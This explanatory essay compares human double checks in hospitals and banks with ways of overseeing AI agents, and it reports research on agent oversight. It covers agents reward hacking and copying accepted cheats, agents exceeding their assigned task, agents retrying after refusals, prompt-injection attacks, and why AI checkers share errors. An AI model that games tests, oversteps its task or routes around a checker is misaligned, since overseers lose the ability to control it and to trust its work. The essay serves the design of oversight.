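*Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) describes how Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Michigan spent five years trying to get nurses to do independent double checks properly. At least four improvement projects made no appreciable difference to medication errors. For medicines that needed the check, the hospital's software locked a nurse's computer until a second nurse signed. Finding a second nurse took 7.5 minutes on average and up to 32.

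After another error in 2019, a team investigated the checks in the paediatric intensive care unit. The team expected to find ways to improve them, but found so little evidence for them that the unit went back to single checks for most of the medicines concerned. The pilot excluded chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition because they had different staffing and procedures.

In the first year, the error rate for these medicines fell from 1.21% to 0.78%. But in the longer study, researchers reviewed 37,968 doses of high-risk medicines for 4,417 children over 40 months and found no significant change in reported errors, deaths or length of stay.

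However, reported errors are a weak measure. Observers in Sydney, who used a much broader definition of error, counted 72 errors per 100 doses, while the reported rate in Michigan was around one in 100. A second nurse might also report mistakes, so removing that nurse could reduce the number of reports without making patients any safer. Deaths have too many other causes to reveal a small effect. The study also compared different periods, and other things in the unit may have changed between them.

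Even so, this is useful evidence that some gates can be removed. The medicines were dangerous and the children were very ill, so if the second nurse had been catching many serious errors, some sign of them would probably have appeared after the change. The unit also kept voluntary checks, so nurses could still ask a colleague when they were unsure. A year later, 92% of its nurses felt encouraged to ask questions about medicines. In Sydney, voluntary checks were the ones associated with fewer errors.

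Other hospitals are following. Fylan and colleagues plan to test removing routine double checks in six clinical services across three British hospital trusts. Electronic systems will no longer require a second signature, and the trusts will encourage new or temporary nurses to ask a colleague about particular steps, such as difficult calculations. This would make a permanent gate more like a probationary one, although the 2026 trial suggests that experienced nurses may gain more from a full independent check. Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids* announces a similar programme in 10 Australian hospitals, which now require two nurses to check 70–90% of children's medicines.

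These programmes are a response to evidence about errors, but Fylan and colleagues note that hospitals also use double checks to stop staff diverting controlled drugs such as opioids. A second signature could make such theft harder even if it rarely caught a wrong dose.

### The pause before surgery

Surgical checklists, which include the pause before the first incision, have also had mixed results. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reports what happened when eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, introduced a 19-item list. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

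In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals, in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and complications barely changed. Ontario's hospitals started with much lower rates, so they had less room to improve. The whole province was also adopting checklists, and some teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversation. Neither study isolates the effect of a second person, because the checklists also prompt staff to take steps such as giving antibiotics on time.

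### Two mistakes at Citigroup

Banks publish much less about their errors than hospitals do, but two mistakes at Citigroup show how several people can approve the same wrong payment.

In August 2020, Citigroup meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but it sent about $900 million (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). One contractor had entered the payment, a second had checked it, and a manager at the bank had approved it. To pay the interest the way they had chosen, they had to enter a repayment of the whole loan and divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting it required setting three fields in the software. All three people believed that setting one was enough, so the principal went to the lenders.

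If three people each missed 20% of errors independently, all three would miss the same one only 0.8% of the time. But these three shared a false belief about the software, and a fourth colleague with the same belief would have approved the payment too. According to the law firm Choate (2022), some lenders returned about $385 million, but others refused to return their share, which came to more than $500 million. A court ruled that they could keep it, and an appeal court did not overturn that ruling until September 2022.

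The second mistake came in April 2024, when the bank credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a syndicated Financial Times report, traces it to four small payments that got stuck in the system after a sanctions check. Technical staff told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete but didn't. A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed them.

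A third employee found the error 90 minutes after the bank posted the credit, after noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank. An impossible sum is easier to notice when it throws off a whole bank's balances than when it appears in a rarely used form full of zeros, so the third employee wasn't necessarily more careful than the other two.

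According to the same report, Citigroup had 10 "near misses" of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the funds. Former regulators and risk managers considered near misses of this size unusual. Banks don't have to report near misses, so nobody can calculate what share of large errors approvers catch.

### Making a second check find more

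A bank can make its approvers more independent by hiding the first person's entry. The approver types the account number from the customer's instruction, instead of looking at a number already entered and clicking "approve", and the software compares the two entries. This prevents approvers from approving out of habit without reading. But if the instruction is wrong, both people will copy the same wrong number.

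An approver can catch that kind of error only by using different information. They might phone the customer on a number already on file, or compare the account with earlier payments to the same supplier. Different information also exposed the $81 trillion credit, through the balances, and Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale, through an inquiry.

Checkers also do better when they know what to look for. ISMP describes a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist. When the checklist included a prompt to verify the patient's identity, the nurses caught 80% of the cases where the medicine was for a different patient, compared with 15% without the prompt. For a wire transfer, "compare the last four digits with the account on file" is likely to work better than "check the payment details".

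Some of the highest detection rates come from pharmacies. In one study that ISMP cites, an independent check caught 95% of dispensing errors and cut the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. Those checkers had good reason to expect errors, because one in 20 prescriptions contained one. If an approver rarely sees a real error, the organisation can plant fake ones. Airports do this by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, so that screeners find something often enough to keep looking.

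A bank could likewise slip false payments into its approvers' queues, with software that cancels any they release. This would also measure how many errors the approvers catch, which the bank can't learn from a clean record. If they stopped 160 of 200 planted errors, their miss rate for errors of that kind would be about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 26%. But the bank can plant only errors that someone has thought of. If everyone at Citigroup had misunderstood the software used for the Revlon payment in the same way, nobody would have thought to plant that error.

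A machine catches some errors more reliably than a second person does. ISMP considers barcode scanning more reliable for confirming the drug, dose and patient, and would reserve the second nurse for problems such as a wrongly programmed infusion pump. Payment software can reject an amount larger than the bank's entire assets, as reliably on the ten-thousandth payment as on the first. A colleague is more useful for checking what the software can't, such as whether the customer really asked for the money to go to a new account.

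## Who can catch an AI agent's errors?

A person or another AI agent can check what an AI agent proposes. People tire of approving requests and may understand the work less well than the agent does. A second agent can check every request without tiring, but it often makes the same mistakes as the first.

### Two thousand requests a day

Suppose the bank's payment agent sends 2,000 requests a day for approval, and each takes two minutes to check properly. That is about 67 hours of checking a day, enough to keep eight full-time reviewers busy without a break. If the bank assigns only two people, they have 29 seconds for each request.

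*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. It cites Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

Approval fatigue means that people stop reading requests closely after approving many of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity called it a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. The document also describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

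Sending more requests to a reviewer can make an approval gate less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers 500. The second guard can have the worse outcome, because routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs to catch a dangerous one. This result comes from a model of reviewers, not an experiment with people, so it doesn't show how quickly real approvers tire.

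Some people switch the approval gate off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, which spared them from answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

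### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Users also let agents act without case-by-case approval more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on an Anthropic study, says that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users let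 the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

That can be a sensible way to supervise programming, where people can often restore an earlier version of the code, but it would be a poor way to supervise wire transfers, which the bank can't reverse. The figures may exaggerate the effect of experience, because people who found the agent unreliable probably gave up before their 750th session.

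A high approval rate can't show whether people are reading the requests. All three approvers below approve 97% of 1,000 requests.

| Agent and approver | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Bad requests approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable agent, careful approver | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreliable agent, careless approver | 150 | 30 | 0 | 120 |
| Reliable agent, approver who refuses at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 29 |

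Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by habit. They reject only 3% of individual commands, but this difference doesn't prove that they overlook dangerous ones. Most commands are probably harmless, and users may reject a plan because they would prefer a different one.

The time an approver spends on each request can reveal careless approval. Someone who approves a request in two seconds when it takes 30 seconds to read can't have read it. But an approver who takes two minutes may have been reading carefully or doing something else.

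Planted errors provide better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a programming study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session, but about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

The testers did much worse than the nurses in the 2026 trial, who caught 66% of planted errors when checking alone. But the nurses met errors far more often, and the testers had little reason to worry about the consequences because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic also sells the automated check it compared the testers with. The low stakes can't easily explain the decline during a session, since they didn't change, but testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

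### When the agent knows more than the approver

Checking is harder still when the agent is more skilled than the person. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), discussing AI-generated safety research, gives two reasons. AI agents may make mistakes unlike human ones, so reviewers don't know where to look. And training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people, whether or not it is right. An agent that doesn't understand a payment may still explain it fluently, without the vagueness a reviewer might notice in an employee's explanation.

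In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice errors that look like finished work by having 36 participants complete programming tasks with an agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that the available checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they felt confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. An organisation therefore can't assume that an approver who clicks, scrolls and runs tests is checking the right thing.

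People can also rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. If a bank's software lets people approve with one click but requires a written reason for refusing, it probably encourages approvals.

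A less expert approver can still judge whether the agent is doing what someone asked. A sales manager who can't read code can say whether they wanted the agent to email every customer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners considered whether an action fitted the task they had in mind, what could go wrong and whether they could undo it. Answering these questions takes knowledge of the task and its consequences, but not always of the agent's methods.

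In Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of those seven actions.

That is far better than Anthropic's testers did, but the task was easier in some ways, because more than a third of the actions were overreach and the day was too short to cause much fatigue. Even so, about 40% of the overreach went ahead. Some participants may have approved an action because they liked it, even though the task didn't call for it.

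Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They stopped only about 40% of the overreach. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. So setting their own rules didn't make people stricter when the agent asked.

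An approver may also need information from outside the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. In the wire room, adding a supplier is routine and so is paying one, but paying a supplier that the agent added ten minutes ago deserves a closer look. If the approval screen shows that the account is new, even an inexperienced approver can ask why. The same paper cites research showing that an agent can carry out a different action from the one a user approved, so the software should pay exactly the account and amount that the person approved.

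### Why AI checkers make the same mistakes

Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI agent solves the problem of fatigue, but two agents can make correlated errors, just as two people can.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong, using more than 350 models. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

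Agreement on the same wrong answer is especially harmful because a checker still flags the agent's error when its own wrong answer is different. Suppose the checker also gets half of the questions the agent misses wrong. If both chose their wrong answers at random from the same three options, about 17% of the agent's errors would pass unnoticed. If they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, 30% would.

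Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies, so a bank that bought the two best models it could find might get two that make very similar errors. When the researchers used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

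Another way to compare two models is to measure how much more often they are both right or both wrong than chance would predict. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. Suppose they actually match on 91%. That is halfway from 82% to 100%, so their "error consistency" is 0.5. The general formula is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where both terms are the share of questions on which the results match.

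If an agent and its checker are each right on 90% of questions, an error consistency of 0.5 would greatly weaken the check. One model would be right and the other wrong on 9% of questions, so each would be wrong alone on 4.5% and both would be wrong on 5.5%. The checker would therefore be wrong on 55% of the questions the agent gets wrong, instead of the 10% expected if their errors were independent.

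Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the models' confidence. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. The researchers also asked nine models to judge written answers, and each favoured models that made similar mistakes to its own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

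Both studies relied heavily on multiple-choice questions, where many models may choose the same tempting wrong option. Neither shows why better models make more similar mistakes. However, studies in 2026 found the same problem with newer models and other tasks.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. Kohli estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth by dividing the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × r, where r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. The same estimate for people ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a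 wrong answer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, as judges. Each picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. With that correlation and an error rate of 8%, a second judge will be wrong about 60% of the time when the first is wrong.

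Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

The pattern also holds for law and forecasting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for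 human forecasters. This is a good reason to keep a person among the checkers, if that person has time to read the work.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

AI agents that share records can also learn bad habits from one another, such as reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

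As in Ghosh's experiment, each programming problem had a faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In some experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which usually showed whether each one was accepted or rejected.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some agents cheated without an example to copy. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence in the instructions, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

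Agents copied a cheat less often when it was labelled as rejected, but many still copied it. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat (59 agents) still copied it. They could learn from the rejected code how to pass a test that no correct solution could pass.

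Something similar could happen in a bank. Suppose its agents can make payments of up to $1,000 without approval, and one of them splits a $4,000 invoice into four payments of $1,000. If other agents can read this in a shared log, they may start splitting invoices too. A reviewer who blocks the split payments but leaves them in the log may not stop other agents from copying them. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread, but hasn't yet run that test.

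Warnings worked better before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record. So if a second checker finds a problem in work the first has already approved, it may be too late to stop other agents from copying that work.

The effect varied greatly between models. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But in another study Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's models aren't immune. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems that an honest agent couldn't complete, so the 94% figure doesn't predict how often agents would copy a bad payment when they could make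 a correct one.

The reviewer experiment also gives some reason for optimism about AI checkers. GPT-5.6 Luna copied the cheat a third of the time when writing code, but rejected nearly every cheat when reviewing code. Separating the two jobs helped even though the same model did both.

### What AI checkers do well

An AI checker can examine every action, apply the same instructions each time and run overnight. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with such a check. Anthropic tested the check on the same dangerous commands it had shown to the 1,053 testers. The check blocked 89% of them, compared with 13.6% for the testers, and its performance did not decline during long sessions.

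The testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. A second checker is hardly worth the delay if they are inattentive and tend to miss the same cases as the first.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for risky work. In addition, the harm was graded by a model, which may miss some of the same problems the checker misses.

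The checker did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic reports that a quick first filter missed only 6.6% but stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reviewed whatever the first had stopped, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but let more of the bad actions through. With 2,000 harmless requests a day, the second stage would reduce false alarms from 170 to eight.

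Agents often look for another route after a refusal. If each attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three will succeed 43% of the time. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A bank could similarly require a person to approve a payment after the first refusal.

AI checkers can also help against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 720 attacks on several agents. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, 19% of the attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 6% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the extra safeguards, so the Claude result is weak evidence of how much the checker helped.

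### Which kinds of independence a checker has

A checker can be independent of the agent in several ways. It can be a different model or a person, it can work without seeing the agent's reasoning, and it can use evidence that the agent didn't supply. Many checkers are independent in only some of these ways.

| Who checks a payment | Different model or a person? | Avoids the agent's reasoning? | Has separate evidence? |
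| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same agent, asked to look again | No | No | No |
| A new copy, given only the payment and invoice | No | Yes | No |
| Another company's model, given the same two things | Yes, but may share errors | Yes | No |
| A new copy, given the payment and the supplier's account on file | No | Yes | Yes |
| A person who reads the agent's summary | Yes | No | No |
| A person who telephones the supplier before seeing the summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |

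Using a different model for the second review seems to help somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 computer programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by new copies of Claude found 43% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 57%. If Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses had been independent, the two models would have found about 64%.

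The gain might have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, because the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The study was small and had one author, who excluded one set of Claude reviews because it might not have been genuine model output. Using different models also created some extra work, because about 9% of the other models' false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge, often when they flagged real features of Claude or its tools as nonexistent.

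A checker from a different model family may not make different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, contrary to expectation, an auditor from another family did not share fewer errors with the original judge. The largest improvements came from checkers whose errors did differ. A bank can test whether two agents make different errors by giving them the same planted errors and counting how many they both miss.

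Anthropic relies more on restricting what its checker sees. The checker is also a Claude model, but it reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, much as Horten's officials found it harder to agree on a bribe when they couldn't talk. The restriction also keeps the checker from seeing most instructions hidden in files and web pages. When Anthropic let the checker see the excluded material, it did worse on Anthropic's test of agents overstepping.

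A checker given limited information can't always tell where a detail came from. If a checker in the wire room sees only a request to pay "account 4471", it can't tell whether the agent copied the number from a genuine invoice or made it up. The bank can give the checker the account number already on file instead of the invoice, so that it can spot a change without reading text that a thief may have written.

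In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not want it to overwrite the project's history. The person giving the instruction usually knows what they meant, even if the agent is much better at coding. The software can therefore prompt them with a narrow question, such as "Did you want to pay this supplier's new account?", and leave the routine checks to machines.

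## Can a gate show who was responsible for an action?

Even when an approver misses a mistake, the record shows who approved the action. This helps with attribution, which means establishing afterwards who proposed, approved and carried out an action. An approval gate can therefore be useful even when it stops nothing, provided that the people named in the record made the decisions. When an AI agent does the work, the people named may not have made them.

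### What a second name adds

When the senior employee in the wire room prepares the $4 million payment, the payment system records the employee's log-in, the time, the amount and the account. The gate adds the approver's log-in and the time of approval, and links both to the exact payment released. If the money goes to the wrong place, the bank knows which two people to ask, and neither can easily deny knowing about the payment.

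Hospitals commonly require a colleague to watch a nurse discard any leftover controlled drug, such as morphine, and sign as a witness. Without a witness, a nurse who opened a 10 mg vial and gave the patient 4 mg could keep the other 6 mg and record it as discarded. If morphine keeps going missing, an investigator can look for a nurse who discards far more than others on the same ward, or for two people who always sign for each other.

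The witness also protects an honest nurse. Without one, a nurse accused of keeping the 6 mg can't prove otherwise, and twenty years of good conduct don't show what happened to this vial. So even a proven expert may want the gate to stay.

Banks forbid staff to share passwords for a similar reason. If six people in the wire room use one log-in, the log shows only that one of the six sent the payment. If an employee uses a colleague's password to approve their own payment, the record shows that two people were involved when only one was. That is worse than having no record, because it implicates an innocent colleague.

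### When each signatory blames the other

Recording two names for an action can also make it harder to tell who was responsible. After a bad payment, the employee who prepared it may truthfully say that a colleague approved it, and the colleague may truthfully say that the employee had never been wrong before. Three people passed Citigroup's $900 million payment to Revlon's lenders, and a list of their names doesn't show which of them should have known how the software worked.

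Signatures also look the same whether or not the signer paid attention. A busy nurse might sign at the end of a shift for a vial that a colleague emptied hours earlier, so two signatures don't prove that two people looked.

An organisation can reduce this problem by having each signer vouch for something specific. "Approved" could mean almost anything, whereas the bank can check "I rang the customer on the number we have on file and she confirmed the account" against its telephone records. If the preparer vouches for the amount and the approver for the account, it is also harder for them to blame each other. But this takes longer, and a statement that the approver only has to tick will soon mean as little as "approved".

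### Whose name goes on an agent's work

The easiest way to give an AI agent access to a company's systems is to let it use an employee's log-in. This creates the same problem as a password shared between two employees. The log will record a refund under the employee's name even if the agent issued it while the employee was at lunch. A dishonest employee can also blame the agent for their own theft.

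Agents can also pass work to other agents. A customer-service agent might pass a complaint to a refunds agent, which might pass the payment to a third agent. The payment system records only the third agent, or the employee whose log-in all three use.

An agent may also act on text from a stranger. Even if nobody has hijacked the agent, an ordinary email from a customer can supply the amount of a refund and the card that receives it, in which case the employee named in the log chose neither the amount nor the card.

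NIST, the US standards institute, is working on these problems. Its draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Access systems would distinguish agents from people, and logs would link each action to the agent that took it. The project would also link agents to the users they act for and track where the agents' instructions and data came from.

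One of the standards is OAuth, which lets a program act for someone without their password. The program gets a token, a digital pass that permits certain actions, usually for a limited time. A company can give an agent its own token and cancel it without locking the employee out. But a thief may be able to use a stolen token. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on how to avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

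In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask readers how to tie an agent's identity to a human's when a person has to approve its actions, and how to make logs tamper-proof. They also ask about non-repudiation, which means that nobody can plausibly deny an action afterwards. Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper, said in the conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that it drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published blog posts on the subject, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), on why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples. It starts with agents inside an organisation, where the organisation has more control, and leaves out agents from untrusted sources.

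### A refund with an extra zero

Suppose an employee of an online shop tells an agent to process the morning's refund requests. One customer has returned a $48 kettle, but the agent refunds $480. The shop requires approval for refunds above $100, and a supervisor approved this one. The agent works under the employee's account, so the payment log shows only the employee's name, the time and the amount.

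To find out what happened, the shop needs a record that ties five things together.

| Entry | What it holds for this refund | What the shop can learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructing person | The employee's name and exact request | Whether the employee asked for $480 |
| Agent and version | The agent's model, instructions and tools, and any other agent that passed it the job | Which other refunds may have the same fault |
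| Exact action | The amount, card and order number, with the email and refund policy the agent read | Whether the extra zero came from the email or the agent |
| Approver | The supervisor's name, the time and what the screen showed | Whether the supervisor agreed to $480 or $48 |
| Outcome | The card company's confirmation of what it paid | Whether the payment matched the approval |

If the email asked for $48 and the agent requested $480, the agent made the mistake, and the shop should look for other mistakes by the same version of the agent. If the customer asked for $480, the shop needs software that compares refunds with the original price. If the supervisor's screen showed $48, the software paid an amount nobody had approved. In all three cases, the employee named in the payment log may have done nothing wrong.

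*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for an operating system for agents, would collect much of this automatically. Each agent would declare its name, its version and a build hash, which is a short code computed from its software. For every request, the system would record who made it, which version of the rules applied and what the system decided. It would also store digests, which are similar codes computed from the input and output. Changing one character of an email changes its digest, so the shop could show that a stored email is the one the agent read without copying the customer's message into the log. A separate gateway would hold the passwords and keys, so the agent could not use an employee's.

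The record should also include the version of any policy the agent relied on. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that approves a supplier under a risk limit the company has already replaced. The old policy was still in the company's document store, and when an auditor asks six months later, nothing shows which version the agent used.

Repeating the agent's search may not show the auditor what the agent read. Sulpovar and colleagues ran 50 queries several times over a collection of 1,060 documents. One common search method, which looks for passages with a similar meaning, returned different sets of documents from run to run for 80% of the queries. The organisation therefore has to record what the agent read at the time.

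ContextNest keeps each document's history in a hash chain, in which every new entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. If someone later alters an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. This doesn't prevent tampering, and a person who controlled the whole chain could rebuild it to hide the change. The shop could guard against that by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor.

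### When the record says "Approved" and the person said no

A record of a decision is useful only if the decision controlled what happened next. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in November at three points: the model that chooses an action, the software that runs the model, and the automated workflow that receives the person's answer.

For the first test, they wrote 100 situations in a simulated online shop, such as a request to cancel an order. They ran three models through each situation twice, once with the action approved and once with it rejected. They checked the shop's data for changes instead of relying on the model's account. They measured completed work as well as obedience to refusals, because an agent that did nothing would obey every refusal.

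| Where the decision could fail | Approved actions completed | Rejected actions carried out anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three models in the simulated shop | 293 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| CrewAI, software for running agents, after a pause | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Public workflows | 59 of 59 | 4 of 59 |

The models never carried out a rejected action, though with 100 trials each, the true rate for any one of them could be as high as 3.7%. Some of the seven unfinished approvals were clear mistakes. In one, the model cancelled the first of two orders and then requested approval again for the second, which the person had already approved. Others were more defensible, such as when a model found a price difference and requested the customer's confirmation.

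A running list of what a person has approved and what the agent has finished may help the agent complete approved jobs. On 30 randomly chosen tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol completed 142 of 150 approved jobs with its original instructions and all 150 when it also had such a list. The gain came from only a few tasks, so it could be due to chance.

The surrounding software dropped far more approved actions than the models did. When CrewAI resumed after pausing for a decision, it kept the approval but in half of the runs never did the approved work. After Deng and colleagues repaired the scheduling, all 672 approved actions went through. When a person approved two cancellations in one reply, Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one, in all three tasks and with all three models. With either fault, a customer could be waiting for a refund that was logged as approved.

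A third system, Agno, sometimes acted on approvals that no longer applied. In a simulated bank, a person approved one transfer, then withdrew that approval and approved another. In all four of these runs with each model, Agno made the first transfer before it processed the new message, so the approver's name would be on a payment they had tried to stop.

The workflows came from n8n, a tool for connecting programs and automating tasks. Three of the four that ignored a rejection did not check the approver's answer before replying to a customer, queuing a video for production or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its route for rejections but set the status to "Approved". An investigator who trusted that entry would blame the approver for something they had refused. All four workflows would pass an inspection that checked only whether a gate existed.

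These results don't show how common such faults are, because Deng and colleagues looked for workflows with approval steps they could interpret, chose situations likely to cause trouble, and ran the same few tasks many times. But the faults are easy to test for. The shop can reject a trial refund and check that no money moves, then approve another and check that the right amount moves once. In daily use, it should have someone compare the outcomes on the card company's statement with the approvals, as the wire room does when it reconciles.

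### Repairing, learning and blaming

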